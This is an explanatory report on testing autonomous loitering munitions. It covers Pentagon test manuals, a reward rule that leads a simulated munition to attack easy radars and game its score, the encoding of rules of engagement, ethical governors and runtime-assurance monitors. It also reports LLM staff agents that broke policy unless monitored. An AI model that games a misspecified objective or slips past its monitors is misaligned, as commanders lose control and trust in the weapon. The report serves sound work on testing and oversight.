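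The Pentagon's advice on choosing measures supports this approach, but one of its examples does not. *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, from the office of the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E), advises testers to settle the goal of the test before choosing any measure. It warns that key performance parameters are often insufficient for judging a mission. If officials cannot revise the requirements, the master plan must define the missing characteristics. The guidance also says that "good scores should correspond to desired operational performance" and that measures should not lead to unrealistic tactics, which amounts to a rule against specification gaming. Yet its examples of mission-focused measures include the rate of successful hits, on which the easy-target design wins by 90 per cent to 40.

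DOT&E also prefers continuous measures, such as time or distance, to yes-or-no results. Continuous measures usually need fewer trials and preserve more information. For example, if a test records only whether a radar was silenced, a radar that switched off for five seconds gets the same result as one that stayed off for the whole raid. Recording how many seconds each radar was off distinguishes them.

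This advice was in a guidebook on master plans, which the Department of Defense cancelled in December 2024 when it issued its new manual on the subject. The manual still requires measures of "operational and mission-focused performance", including for groups of systems that work together, but leaves the details to "relevant guidance".

### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds special rules for operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. It took effect on 9 December 2024. (The general instruction on operational testing, issued the same day, cites it under a different number, 5000.97.)

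Much of the manual concerns data, which it divides into four sets. Developers train a model on one set and tune it on a second. They share a third set with testers so that both sides evaluate the model consistently. Testers withhold the fourth set, the independent test data, from the developers, and it has no item in common with the others. The programme manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the test organisations choose and reserve these data. The independent set must represent real operations, include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs.

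Withholding test data keeps developers from fitting their software to the test, but it does less to reveal a wrong objective, as the manual's standard metrics illustrate. Suppose the withheld recordings contain 100 real radars and some decoys, and the munition's software labels 110 emitters as radars, 90 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its positive labels that are right, is 90/110, or 82 per cent. Its recall, the share of real radars that it finds, is 90/100, or 90 per cent. Both metrics measure how well the software recognises radars, and neither depends on which radar the munition then attacks.

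The manual also requires a mission-based risk assessment, which helps determine how much testing a system needs and where to concentrate it. The Department of Defense models the process on system-theoretic process analysis, a safety method for finding harmful interactions between parts that are working correctly, as well as parts that break. An analyst using it could start with the loss of a strike aircraft and work back to the munition's actions that could lead to it, such as attacking a surveillance radar while the engagement radar is transmitting.

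Whether a test examines the munition's own priorities depends on the team. The rules call for an assessment of how components and tactics together contribute to mission success, which would cover the choice of target. But most of the details are about what an enemy might do to the system through gunfire, hacking or attacks on its AI, and a team could assess every one of those threats without questioning what the munition prioritizes.

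Testers must also measure how often a system "correctly performs its assigned tasks" and how often it performs unintended ones. Both counts depend on the list of tasks, so they don't directly test the objective. If the task is "attack an air-defence radar in the box", the easy-target design performs it correctly in 54 of 60 flights, with six misses and no unintended tasks. If the task is "attack the engagement radar before any other", the design never performs it correctly in the same 60 flights, and all 60 count as unintended tasks.

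The manual also requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, a measure that depends less on how the task is worded. Before each trial, testers could ask the commander which radar the munition will attack. A commander who wants the aircraft to survive will name the engagement radar and will be wrong about the easy-target design every time. These wrong predictions would expose the bad score even if nobody had written down why the engagement radar mattered. However, the manual lists the measure under human-machine integration, so testers may treat them as a training problem.

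### The exclusion of reinforcement learning

Paragraph 1.1.b of the manual excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promises to update the manual once test procedures for these types mature. No revised version appears to have come out by early December 2026, almost two years later. Meanwhile, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has added *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) to the same series. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded more generally in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the department needed to update its test policies to support modernisation.

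The manual focuses instead on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) explains why reinforcement learning is harder to test. A model trained by reinforcement makes a sequence of choices to reach a goal in a changing environment, perhaps against an adversary. Testers cannot simply check each choice against a known correct answer, as they can with a supervised model's outputs. Like the manual, the guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning and generative AI to later releases.

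The exclusion matters because reinforcement learning is the method that puts a weapon's goal into a reward function. Suppose the munition uses a supervised model to recognise radars and a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose among them. The manual's procedures apply to the recogniser but not to the policy, even though the "one point per emitter silenced" rule shaped the policy. The munition must still undergo operational testing, because Directive 3000.09 and the general instruction have no such exclusion, but its testers lack specific procedures for the part most likely to contain the wrong objective.

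Hand-written rules get little special attention because the February guidebook calls AI of that kind "just software" that presents nothing new for testers. That is fair with regard to test methods, but hand-written rules can also contain a wrong objective.

### Remedies for weak requirements

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the source of the robot-arm example, attributes weak requirements to uncertainty about the situations a system will meet. Behaviour that is desirable in one situation is often undesirable in another, so a complete requirement would have to specify the available actions and when each is correct. The guidebook also warns that decision-making components may use "deeply buried, undocumented optimization criteria". The munition's scoring rule would be such a criterion if its developers had not shown it to the requirement writers or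 the testers.

The September guidebook recommends several remedies. Programmes should:

- include people with experience of testing autonomous behaviour when they write requirements;
- state what the system should do and leave out how, unless the method matters in itself;
- define which decisions belong to the system;
- ask for the minimum capability needed;
- use measurable goals wherever possible;
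- check requirements for internal conflicts, with formal mathematical methods where they can;
- separate the duties of the autonomy software from those of runtime assurance, the simple monitor that enforces safety limits.

For the munition, this advice might lead to the following requirement: "While strike aircraft are within range of a missile battery, the munition shall prevent the battery's engagement radar from transmitting. It may attack other radars only after it has destroyed that one." The easy-target design fails this requirement on its first flight. The requirement's writers would add that people choose the area, the time limit and the no-strike zones, while the munition chooses its route and when to attack. They would also record the assumption that the battery has only one engagement radar.

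Some of the remedies can also work against the purpose. The guidebook warns that people often mistake their habits for requirements, since a machine may do a task best in a way that no human would, but some habits protect people. A pilot's routine check for friendly radars is part of how the task is done, so a writer who removes the "how" may also remove the check. Measurable goals carry a similar risk, because silenced radars are easier to count than aircraft that pass safely. Asking only for the minimum capability gives a writer another reason to leave out the aircraft. The guidebook notes that some qualitative goals are difficult to quantify, but it does not discuss what happens when a programme substitutes a number that is easier to measure.

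Testers have traditionally checked that a requirement is testable in principle. The February guidebook recommends that, for AI, they also check that somebody could build a workable test programme around it. Testing the revised requirement for the munition takes a realistic radar crew who can decide to switch off their radar, which is harder to arrange than a row of transmitters on a range. The guidebook also recommends that early test results inform both the system's design and the plan for its use.

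### Certifying tasks and testing missions

Task-based certification, another method in the September guidebook, is modeled on how militaries qualify people. A trainee pilot earns permission for simple flights before difficult ones. Officials would likewise certify an autonomous system for particular tasks and add others as it improved. Testers would use realistic scenarios to judge whether the system can perform tasks that a mission needs, instead of marking each written requirement as pass or fail.

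Officials might certify the easy-target design for attacking isolated surveillance radars and refuse to certify it for protecting a strike. That would accurately describe what it can do, and a commander could plan accordingly. But the method can miss a fault, because the Department of Defense advises testers to break complex tasks into smaller ones, such as reaching the box, finding radars, hitting a radar and self-destructing on time. The easy-target design does all of these well. Its fault is in choosing among radars, so testers will miss it unless somebody lists that choice as a task. According to the guidebook, developing realistic scenarios and suitable metrics takes a lot of work, and judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

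A related method uses human performance as a benchmark. Testers could give experienced pilots the same order and the same radars, and compare the pilots' choices with the munition's. The pilots would draw on their unstated knowledge of the mission, so testers would need to explain any consistent difference, even if the written requirement didn't cover it. This method works only where a relevant human standard exists.

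Mission-based testing comes closest to the munition's purpose. Testers put the system into a realistic mission alongside crewed and uncrewed systems, expose them all to a full range of threats at once, and assess the combined effect on mission success. The guidebook advises programmes to define the mission and the desired tactics early and build them into the design, but it describes the test itself as a "final evaluation". It also notes that the test is expensive, that so many participants are difficult to coordinate, and that planners may not represent every threat.

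Simulation lets testers ask the same question earlier. For the largest programmes, the Department of Defense provides for an "early operational assessment" while engineers are still maturing the technology. Test agencies can base this assessment on documents, design reviews and simulations, and they report serious risks to the programme manager and the authority responsible for requirements.

The 60 trials of the munition would suit such a simulation, although the analysts would have to guess the share of trials, *s*, in which the battery's crew switch off their radar. The battery-first design silences the engagement radar in 0.4 + 0.6*s* of trials, and 0.85 + 0.15*s* of the aircraft get through. The easy-target design silences a radar in 0.9 of trials, and 0.75 of the aircraft get through, whatever the value of *s*. Battery-first therefore protects more aircraft even if the crew never switch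 off their radar. But it silences fewer radars whenever *s* is below five-sixths, and testers who ranked the designs by radars silenced would then choose the design that protects fewer aircraft.

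## How are rules of engagement turned into something a machine can follow?

The munition's test plan allows no attacks on friendly radars and none within 500 metres of the hospital. Limits like these belong in rules of engagement. Militaries usually classify the rules for real operations, but four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States published a model set that any country can adapt. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists numbered permissions and prohibitions to choose from, many with blanks to fill in. Rule 30A, for example, permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives inside an area that the drafters specify.

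### What the rules contain

Five subjects matter most for an autonomous weapon:

| Subject | What the rules settle | Example for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act and hostile intent | Whether a force may fire because someone has attacked it or is about to | A radar starts tracking the strike aircraft |
| Identification | How a force must identify a target before attacking | Radio signal plus thermal image |
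| Geography | Where a force may go and what it may attack there | The 10 km box |
| Weapons | Which weapons a force may use, and in what circumstances | No explosive warheads in built-up areas |
| Approval | Which commander must release a rule before anyone uses it | The force commander approves each launch |

Except in self-defence, commanders may do only what the handbook's rules authorise. This structure suits a machine because a programmer can make "no attack" the default and then list the exceptions.

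Hostile intent is much harder to program. It means a threat of imminent force, and one possible sign is illuminating a ship or aircraft with radar. But the handbook also lists illumination with a fire-control radar as a way for a force to find out what someone else intends. The same signal can therefore be a threat or a query, and Cole and colleagues accept that "no checklist" can settle which it is. This problem doesn't arise for the munition, because its order permits attacks on enemy radars whatever their crews intend.

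Missions come from operations orders, not rules of engagement. An attack on a cheap surveillance radar can therefore comply with every rule and still leave strike aircraft exposed.

### Rules that change after the tests

National governments, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations, authorise rules of engagement. Operations staff usually draft them with help from legal advisers. A commander may tighten the rules but must ask higher authority to loosen them. Cole and colleagues call for continuous review because the mission, intelligence, enemy tactics and political guidance can change during an operation. Coalition members may have different rules, so two countries might need different settings for the same munition.

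Developers can prepare for some changes by leaving blanks in the software to fill in later, but every blank adds to the testing. The handbook's rule 31C lists 13 means of identification, from eyesight to magnetic signature, and lets drafters require any combination, which gives 8,191 (2¹³ − 1) possibilities. A munition with sensors for three of the means has seven, and testers could check all seven.

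A blank does not help if the new rule requires a capability the weapon lacks. Suppose headquarters switches to rule 31A, which requires visual identification. Our munition has no camera, so the crew must not launch it. If the message arrives five minutes into the search, the munition will keep applying the old rule for up to 25 minutes, because nobody can contact it. The time limit therefore also caps how long an outdated rule stays in use.

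### Limits set before launch

The simplest way to apply the rules is to turn them into settings. A target library lists the radar signals that a munition may attack, coordinates mark the search area, and a timer ends the search. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues argue in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* that no-fly zones, time limits and requirements for permission let people supervise a machine without constant communication.

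Such settings are easy to test on a range, but somebody must first translate the rules correctly. In civil aviation, for example, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how researchers checked an autonomous aircraft's control system against the Rules of the Air. They used model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the system for any way it could break a rule. They had to select important rules and restate them in formal logic, because some passages can be read in several ways. Formalising the full document of about 15,000 words would not be practical.

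### A filter on each proposed attack

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues designed an "ethical governor" with funding from the US Army Research Office. The robot's main software could propose attacks freely, and the governor could block or modify each one. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds.

The governor stores two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and obligations come from the rules of engagement for the mission. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings and map data into statements such as "target is near a cultural landmark". It then applies this test, where *F* stands for a prohibition and *O* for an obligation:

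permit = not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …)

If the proposal passes, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would cause the least collateral damage. It then compares that damage with the target's "military necessity", a number from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows a low amount, and level 5 allows even a high amount.

Arkin's team published two demonstrations, both with a simulated drone whose main software tried to attack every enemy it recognised. In one, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

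The demonstrations show that the logic can work when its inputs are right, but not how often it would fail in the field, because the team invented the weapon data and assumed that the robot could recognise targets accurately. If the cemetery had been missing from the map, no prohibition would have applied. A person also has to make the hardest judgement for the program, by deciding whether a convoy rates a 2 or a 5.

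The governor's effect on our munition would depend on the wording of the obligation. It would approve every attack on a cheap surveillance radar if the obligation were "enemy air-defence radars must be engaged", but block those attacks if the only obligation were "the battery's engagement radar must be engaged". Even then, if the munition still earned a point for silencing any emitter, it might keep proposing cheap targets until its time ran out, because the governor can request a new plan but cannot change the planner's goal.

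Kekatos (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, applied a version of this idea to language-model agents that help with military staff work, placing a monitor between the agents and the systems they act on. In simulation, the agents violated policy in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. A monitor that refused every action would also prevent violations, so it matters that four in five episodes still ended in a compliant outcome after a refusal.

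### Mission orders with three branches

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California put the constraints into the mission order. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) divides a mission into phases, each of which can end in success, failure or an exception, such as an actual or impending breach of an ethical constraint. The order specifies what the robot does next in each case. In the munition's attack phase, success might mean that the radar is destroyed, and failure might mean that it has gone silent. A friendly radar that starts transmitting next to the target would be an exception.

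The format is so plain because of the school's experience with underwater robots. In the 1990s its researchers gave a vehicle called Phoenix software meant to reason like a submarine commander, and later concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For the next vehicle, Aries, they used a finite set of states and checked every possible outcome. Because each phase has only three branches, an eight-phase mission in which no phase repeats has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, different runs, which a computer can list in full.

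The order is written in a structured language that both people and machines can read. Software then checks it for gaps and contradictions, and a simulator runs it. With funding from the arms maker Raytheon, Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval scenarios: recovering a sailor who fell overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to a hospital ship that appears to be emitting a warship's signals. They concluded that the approach was feasible and recommended a formal qualification process for unmanned systems.

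Like verification, the logic checks would pass "attack any air-defence radar in the box", because it is complete and consistent. The format still helps, because a commander can read the whole order before approving it. Someone who knew about the strike aircraft might notice that no phase mentions them.

### Leaving the judgement to people

Rules of engagement can already reserve decisions for a particular person. A "retained" rule takes effect only when a named commander activates it, case by case or for a set time, area or mission.

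The hospital-ship scenario illustrates the benefit of such a step. An enemy makes the ship emit a warship's signals. In one version, a robot swarm reacts immediately to the signals and attacks the protected ship. In the other, the robots check the signals against other evidence and need a person's permission to use lethal force, but don't get it. Brutzman and colleagues wrote both decision sequences themselves, so the comparison illustrates a design argument and doesn't measure how well real operators would do. An enemy could try the same trick on our munition by putting a transmitter on the hospital's roof.

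The munition cannot request approval in flight, so its crew must obtain it before launch, when they know least about what the munition will encounter. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that designers and military users agree on constraints and preferences in advance, so that the machine's options resemble those a commander would consider. It calls this a hard technical and governance problem because a commander's intent depends on context.

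Some researchers now give the rules to a language model in ordinary English. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten numbered rules of engagement for a checkpoint. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another requires the system to switch to defensive monitoring if the intent is ambiguous. A second model checks the first one's decisions against the rules. The rules don't have to be translated into formal logic, but the models must then interpret what counts as hostile intent, so testers need to check how the models interpret the rules as well as whether they follow them.

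### Three rules for the munition

Suppose the commander wants the munition to follow these rules:

1. Begin a dive only if the target is inside the box and the dive will end before the 30 minutes are up.
2. Attack an emitter only if its signal matches an enemy radar in the library and it is within 1 km of a radar site on the commander's map.
3. Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

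The area and time rule is the easiest to test. Testers can put transmitters 50 metres inside and 50 metres outside the boundary, and switch one on a few seconds before the deadline. If the munition's estimate of its position can be off by 20 metres, the developers should shrink the area by 20 metres on each side.

The identification rule can also be tested, but the results depend on what else is in the search area. Suppose the software accepts 95 per cent of real radars and 10 per cent of decoys. On a test range with one decoy for each radar, 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or 90 per cent, of the emitters it accepts are real. If the enemy deploys nine decoys for each radar, the figure drops to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent, so almost half of the targets accepted are decoys even with the same acceptance rates.

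The third rule is the legal principle of proportionality, and it resists encoding. Suppose the enemy parks the engagement radar 40 metres from the hospital. The original order deals with this by forbidding all attacks within 500 metres. Testers can check that distance easily, but an enemy who learns it can shelter radars near hospitals. If the commander drops the fixed distance and relies on proportionality, a programmer might write:

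attack only if *H* ≤ *k* × *A*

Here *H* is the expected harm to civilians, *A* is the expected military advantage, and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify.

In the earlier trials, a working battery shot down one aircraft in each raid, and attacks on a transmitting engagement radar succeeded four times in ten. The expected advantage of an attack is therefore about 0.4 aircraft saved per raid, but it may be close to zero if the aircraft have already turned back. The harm depends on whether the hospital is full or evacuated. The munition receives the same radio signal in all these cases, so no program can use it to tell them apart. Better sensors or a radio link could supply some of the missing facts.

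They would not supply a value for *k*. The law prohibits "excessive" harm but gives no number for weighing harm to patients against the value of aircraft. A commander could choose a number before launch, but would have to do so before anyone had seen the situation it would apply to.

Militaries sometimes put numbers on civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, uses the US concept of a non-combatant casualty value to set thresholds for acceptable harm. A threshold is easy to encode, but it limits civilian harm without taking military advantage into account. If the limit were one expected death, software that checked only the threshold would approve an attack expected to kill one civilian, even if the attack offered no military advantage.

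### Can such rules be encoded at all?

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School want to show that no technological limit prevents robots from operating under the ethical constraints that already apply to people. Robert McGhee, a senior member of the group, wrote in 2016 that such constraints "are possible today" without further advances in AI. Arkin argues that robots could do better than soldiers in one respect, because a robot has no need to protect itself and can hold its fire when a soldier might shoot at an ambiguous figure out of fear.

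*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may have to act without communications, or faster than a commander can intervene. This argument is the most relevant to our munition because, once the crew has launched it, only the rules in its software can prevent a bad attack.

Sceptics reply that the most important rules are the hardest to put into code. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes proportionality and the distinction between military and non-military targets as fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore difficult to turn into constraints. In *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, Carswell, writing as a Red Cross delegate and former military lawyer, says that treaties and customary law do not translate easily into rules of engagement even for human forces. Soldiers can at least use common sense where the wording is inadequate.

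The sceptics are right about proportionality as a general rule, but a weapon with a narrow task may not need to judge it. Before launch, the commander can consider the worst case that the settings allow, such as a radar 501 metres from a full hospital. If an attack there would be acceptable, the software only has to enforce the minimum distance. Cole and colleagues note that commanders may impose stricter standards than the law does, including a ban on any attack likely to cause collateral damage, and such standards are much easier to encode.

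A worst-case judgement works for a weapon that attacks one type of target in a small area for half an hour. It would work badly for one that searched a city for many types of target over a week, because it would either forbid nearly every attack or permit attacks that nobody had properly considered.

### DARPA's attempt to measure compliance

Testers may be able to score a machine's behaviour even where nobody can write the rule as code. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, is trying to develop benchmarks for this in its *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme does not build autonomous systems. Its benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. They are for developmental and operational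 testers, and adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of the ethical performance they measure.

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. As of early December 2026, it should be near its end, but it does not appear to have published overall results.

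The most detailed recent work of this kind is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded benchmark. *REBAR* breaks the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, then 135 "observables" that a computer can record in simulation. Diller and colleagues applied the benchmark to a simulated drone that searches an area and reports assets such as a mobile radar.

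Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone either passes or fails it. The score for a group is the lowest difficulty among the observables the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure records the share it passed. For example, suppose three observables have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails only the easiest one, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67 per cent. An official who ranked systems by score alone would rank the drone higher for failing, so the score and confidence need to be considered together.

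In the vehicle-detection example, "difficulty" depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, which can make a vehicle harder to see but don't make it harder to decide whether to attack. Other tests vary the number of bystanders, which comes closer to an ethical problem. The drone also receives its target priorities as an input, so the benchmark can test whether the drone follows them, but a drone with the wrong priorities could still score well.

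Combining many ethical measures into one result creates another chance for error. The University of New South Wales shares an ASIMOV contract with Arizona State University (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), the New South Wales researchers Akay, Tolley and Abbass propose calculating each measure's weight from simulation data, because people cannot judge thousands of runs. If casualties are similarly high in every scenario, they receive less weight. That is reasonable for choosing among the options, since casualties don't help distinguish them, but it could hide a good reason to reject them all.

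Akay and colleagues also argue that a measure should not get a high weight if it varies by a similar amount under every option, but the simplest of their three formulas gives such measures more weight. For example, if risk to troops varies equally under two options, while civilian harm varies nine times as much under one as under the other, the formula gives risk to troops a weight of 0.68 and civilian harm 0.32. An evaluator who used the formula without checking it would judge weapons by a misspecified objective.

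They leave any ethical principle that nobody can measure to the commander, who assesses it before choosing a course of action.

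## What makes the weapon stop?

A limit on where the munition may fly is useful only if something enforces it. During a test, either the range's safety equipment or the munition's own software can do this. The safety equipment protects people during the test but stays on the range, so the software, called tactical abort logic, must still work after a crew launches the munition at an enemy.

Range staff start with exclusion zones, which keep people away from anywhere the munition or its debris might land. Some test aircraft, such as the US Air Force's experimental X-62A jet, carry safety pilots who can take the controls. An uncrewed vehicle may carry a flight termination system, a separate receiver that cuts the engine or destroys the vehicle when a safety officer sends the command. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook also suggests emergency stop buttons and interlocks for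 testers.

When a safety officer ends a flight, testers learn little about the munition's own software. Suppose the officer destroys the munition on three of 40 flights because it is heading for the edge of the range. If the testers discard those flights, the munition obeyed its area limit on 37 of 37. If they count them as failures, it obeyed the limit on 37 of 40. Neither figure is reliable, because nobody knows whether the software would have turned the munition back in time on the other three flights.

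Testers can fix this by drawing the munition's search box well inside the line at which the officer acts. They can then see whether the munition turns back at its own boundary or crosses it before the officer acts. On a small range, this means testing with a smaller box.

### Abort conditions for the munition

An abort condition is a state of affairs in which a weapon must break off, ask an operator or destroy itself. The munition might have these:

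| Condition | Response | How testers can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 minutes run out | Fly to a preset empty spot and self-destruct | Provide no valid target |
| The munition is about to leave the box | Turn back; self-destruct if it crosses the edge anyway | Put a tempting emitter just outside |
| The target's signal stops matching during a dive | Self-destruct in the air | Switch the radar off mid-dive |
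| The munition can no longer tell where it is | Self-destruct once the possible error is too large | Jam satellite navigation |
| The radio link fails | Carry on, because the crew expects no link | Check that silence changes nothing |
| The crew sends a recall (only in a version with a radio) | Break off and fly to the empty spot | Send it during transit, search and dive |

Each response has a drawback. An enemy crew who knew about the third could waste the munition by switching off their radar at the right moment. Testers therefore need to count unnecessary aborts as well as missed ones.

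### From the directive to a design

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to break off an attack or ask an operator if it cannot finish within set limits. The 2012 version limited only time, and the 2023 version added a limit on area, as Scharre points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

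The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends an abort function that puts the system into a "safe state", meaning a state with acceptable risk for what the system is doing at the time. By the guide's definition, an armed weapon is unsafe in storage but safe during an attack ("except to the enemy"). Programmes don't have to follow the guide's precepts, but they should record their reasons for departing from one.

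Developers therefore have to choose a safe state for each phase of the flight. Self-destruction may be acceptable over the search area but dangerous over friendly troops on the way there. The guide recommends choosing in advance where along the route a vehicle can land, destroy itself or make its explosives inert.

If there is a radio link, the operator's abort command should bypass the AI software, possibly through its own channel, so that a fault in the AI cannot block it. The weapon must also reject forged commands, or an enemy could stop an attack by sending a fake recall. Old commands are also a hazard. In one example from the Department of Defense's guide, a drone loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. If the link returns, the drone and its weapons should go back to the planned or expected state. The guide also advises designers to consider giving safety-related commands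 an expiry time.

A preset response can fail if it is poorly chosen. The guide describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat switched to its preset safe state, as designed, and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

The guide also calls for specific tests of how the munition switches to an abort. It can enter self-destruction from transit, search or attack, so testers have to trigger self-destruction from each. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a suitable method, failure path testing, in which testers feed a system invalid inputs, cut its network connection or exhaust its memory. They automate these tests where possible and repeat them after each software change.

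### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance puts a simple, trusted monitor between a complex controller and the vehicle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with an example where the complex controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

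The munition could use the same arrangement to stay inside its box:

1. The complex controller, here the software that searches for radars, proposes a command such as "fly east".
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the munition in the next fraction of a second.
3. A switching rule checks whether the munition would still be safe there.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a simple fallback takes over and turns the munition back towards the centre.

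*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

command sent = the controller's command if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the fallback's command

A state is "safe" here only if the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on, which is stricter than being "allowed". Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its position is allowed because it has not yet hit the wall, but the car is not safe because no brakes could stop it in time.

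The monitor does not need to model how the complex controller reaches its decisions, so engineers can verify the monitor once and keep it when they replace or retrain the controller. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the vehicle moves, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. It presents the wrapper mainly as a way to test risky behaviour safely, though it also allows for monitoring during deployment. The wrapper can therefore serve as range safety equipment during trials or, if it stays in the weapon, as tactical abort logic. If developers remove it after the trials, the fielded weapon lacks a protection it had in every test. Even if developers keep it, testers should record how often it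 intervened, because frequent interventions indicate a poor controller.

### How far inside the fence?

A geofence is a boundary that software tells a vehicle not to cross. The monitor must act before the munition reaches the edge of the box, and the necessary margin follows from its speed and how tightly it can turn. Suppose it flies at 40 metres per second and the fallback banks it at 45 degrees. The radius of a level turn is

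*r* = *v*² / (*g* × tan *φ*)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *φ* is the angle of bank. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the radius is 1,600/9.81, or 163 metres. A munition flying straight at the edge gets 163 metres closer before its path runs parallel to it.

If the monitor and the controls need 1.5 seconds to start the turn, the munition covers another 60 metres. Its estimate of its position may also be wrong by 20 metres, as in the earlier example. In still air the margin is therefore

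163 + 60 + 20 = 243 metres

Wind increases the margin needed. With a 10 m/s tailwind, the munition approaches the edge at 50 m/s and covers 75 metres before it starts to turn. The wind also carries it sideways during the turn, which now takes about 232 metres. The margin rises to 232 + 75 + 20, or 327 metres. A munition with the still-air margin could pass every test in calm weather and still overshoot by 84 metres in this wind.

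A cautious developer might place the monitor's line 330 metres inside the box on every side. The munition could then search a square 9.34 km wide, which is 87 per cent of the box. It could still attack radars in the outer strip, because it doesn't need room to turn back when it dives, but the monitor would need a separate rule to check that the dive will end inside the box.

Developers could recover some of the lost area with a monitor that repeatedly simulates the fallback turn from the munition's current position and heading, and intervenes only when the turn would barely fit. The munition could then fly along the edge without triggering the monitor. This would require more computation in flight, and developers would have more code to verify.

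### Limits that nobody wrote down

The easy-target design from the earlier trials would never trigger this monitor, because it attacks the wrong radar without leaving the box or exceeding its time limit. Runtime assurance enforces only written limits, and none of them specifies which radar to attack.

A developer could add a limit that bars the weapon from diving at a surveillance radar while the battery's engagement radar may still be working. The monitor would then block the easy-target design's attacks. But the developer would have to find the fault in the objective before writing that limit. The limit is still worth having because it would remain in force if later training brought the fault back.

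*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that earlier work on monitors has concentrated on the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead tests whether the vehicle could still complete its mission after a high-level command, given the remaining checkpoints and budget. The munition's budget is one warhead, so a similar monitor could reject any dive that used the warhead before the engagement radar was out of action. A person would still have to describe the mission correctly.

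Even physical limits can be hard to define. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls it a significant challenge to work out a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. The monitor also depends on accurate inputs. If an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals that shift the munition's estimated position by 2 km, the monitor will keep the munition inside a box that is 2 km out of place.

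### Should a jammed weapon give up?

Developers might add a radio so that the crew can recall the munition. The Department of Defense's safety guide recommends that a system enter a safe state when it unexpectedly loses communications for a preset time. That works well against accidental failures, but in war it lets an enemy defeat the munition with a jammer.

In an invented example, a crew launches 100 munitions and the enemy jams 60 of them. The crew would want to recall 5 per cent of flights, jammed or not, perhaps because the strike has been called off. If the munition aborts whenever it loses the link, all 60 jammed flights are wasted. If it carries on, 57 of them proceed as the crew wishes and three proceed against its wishes.

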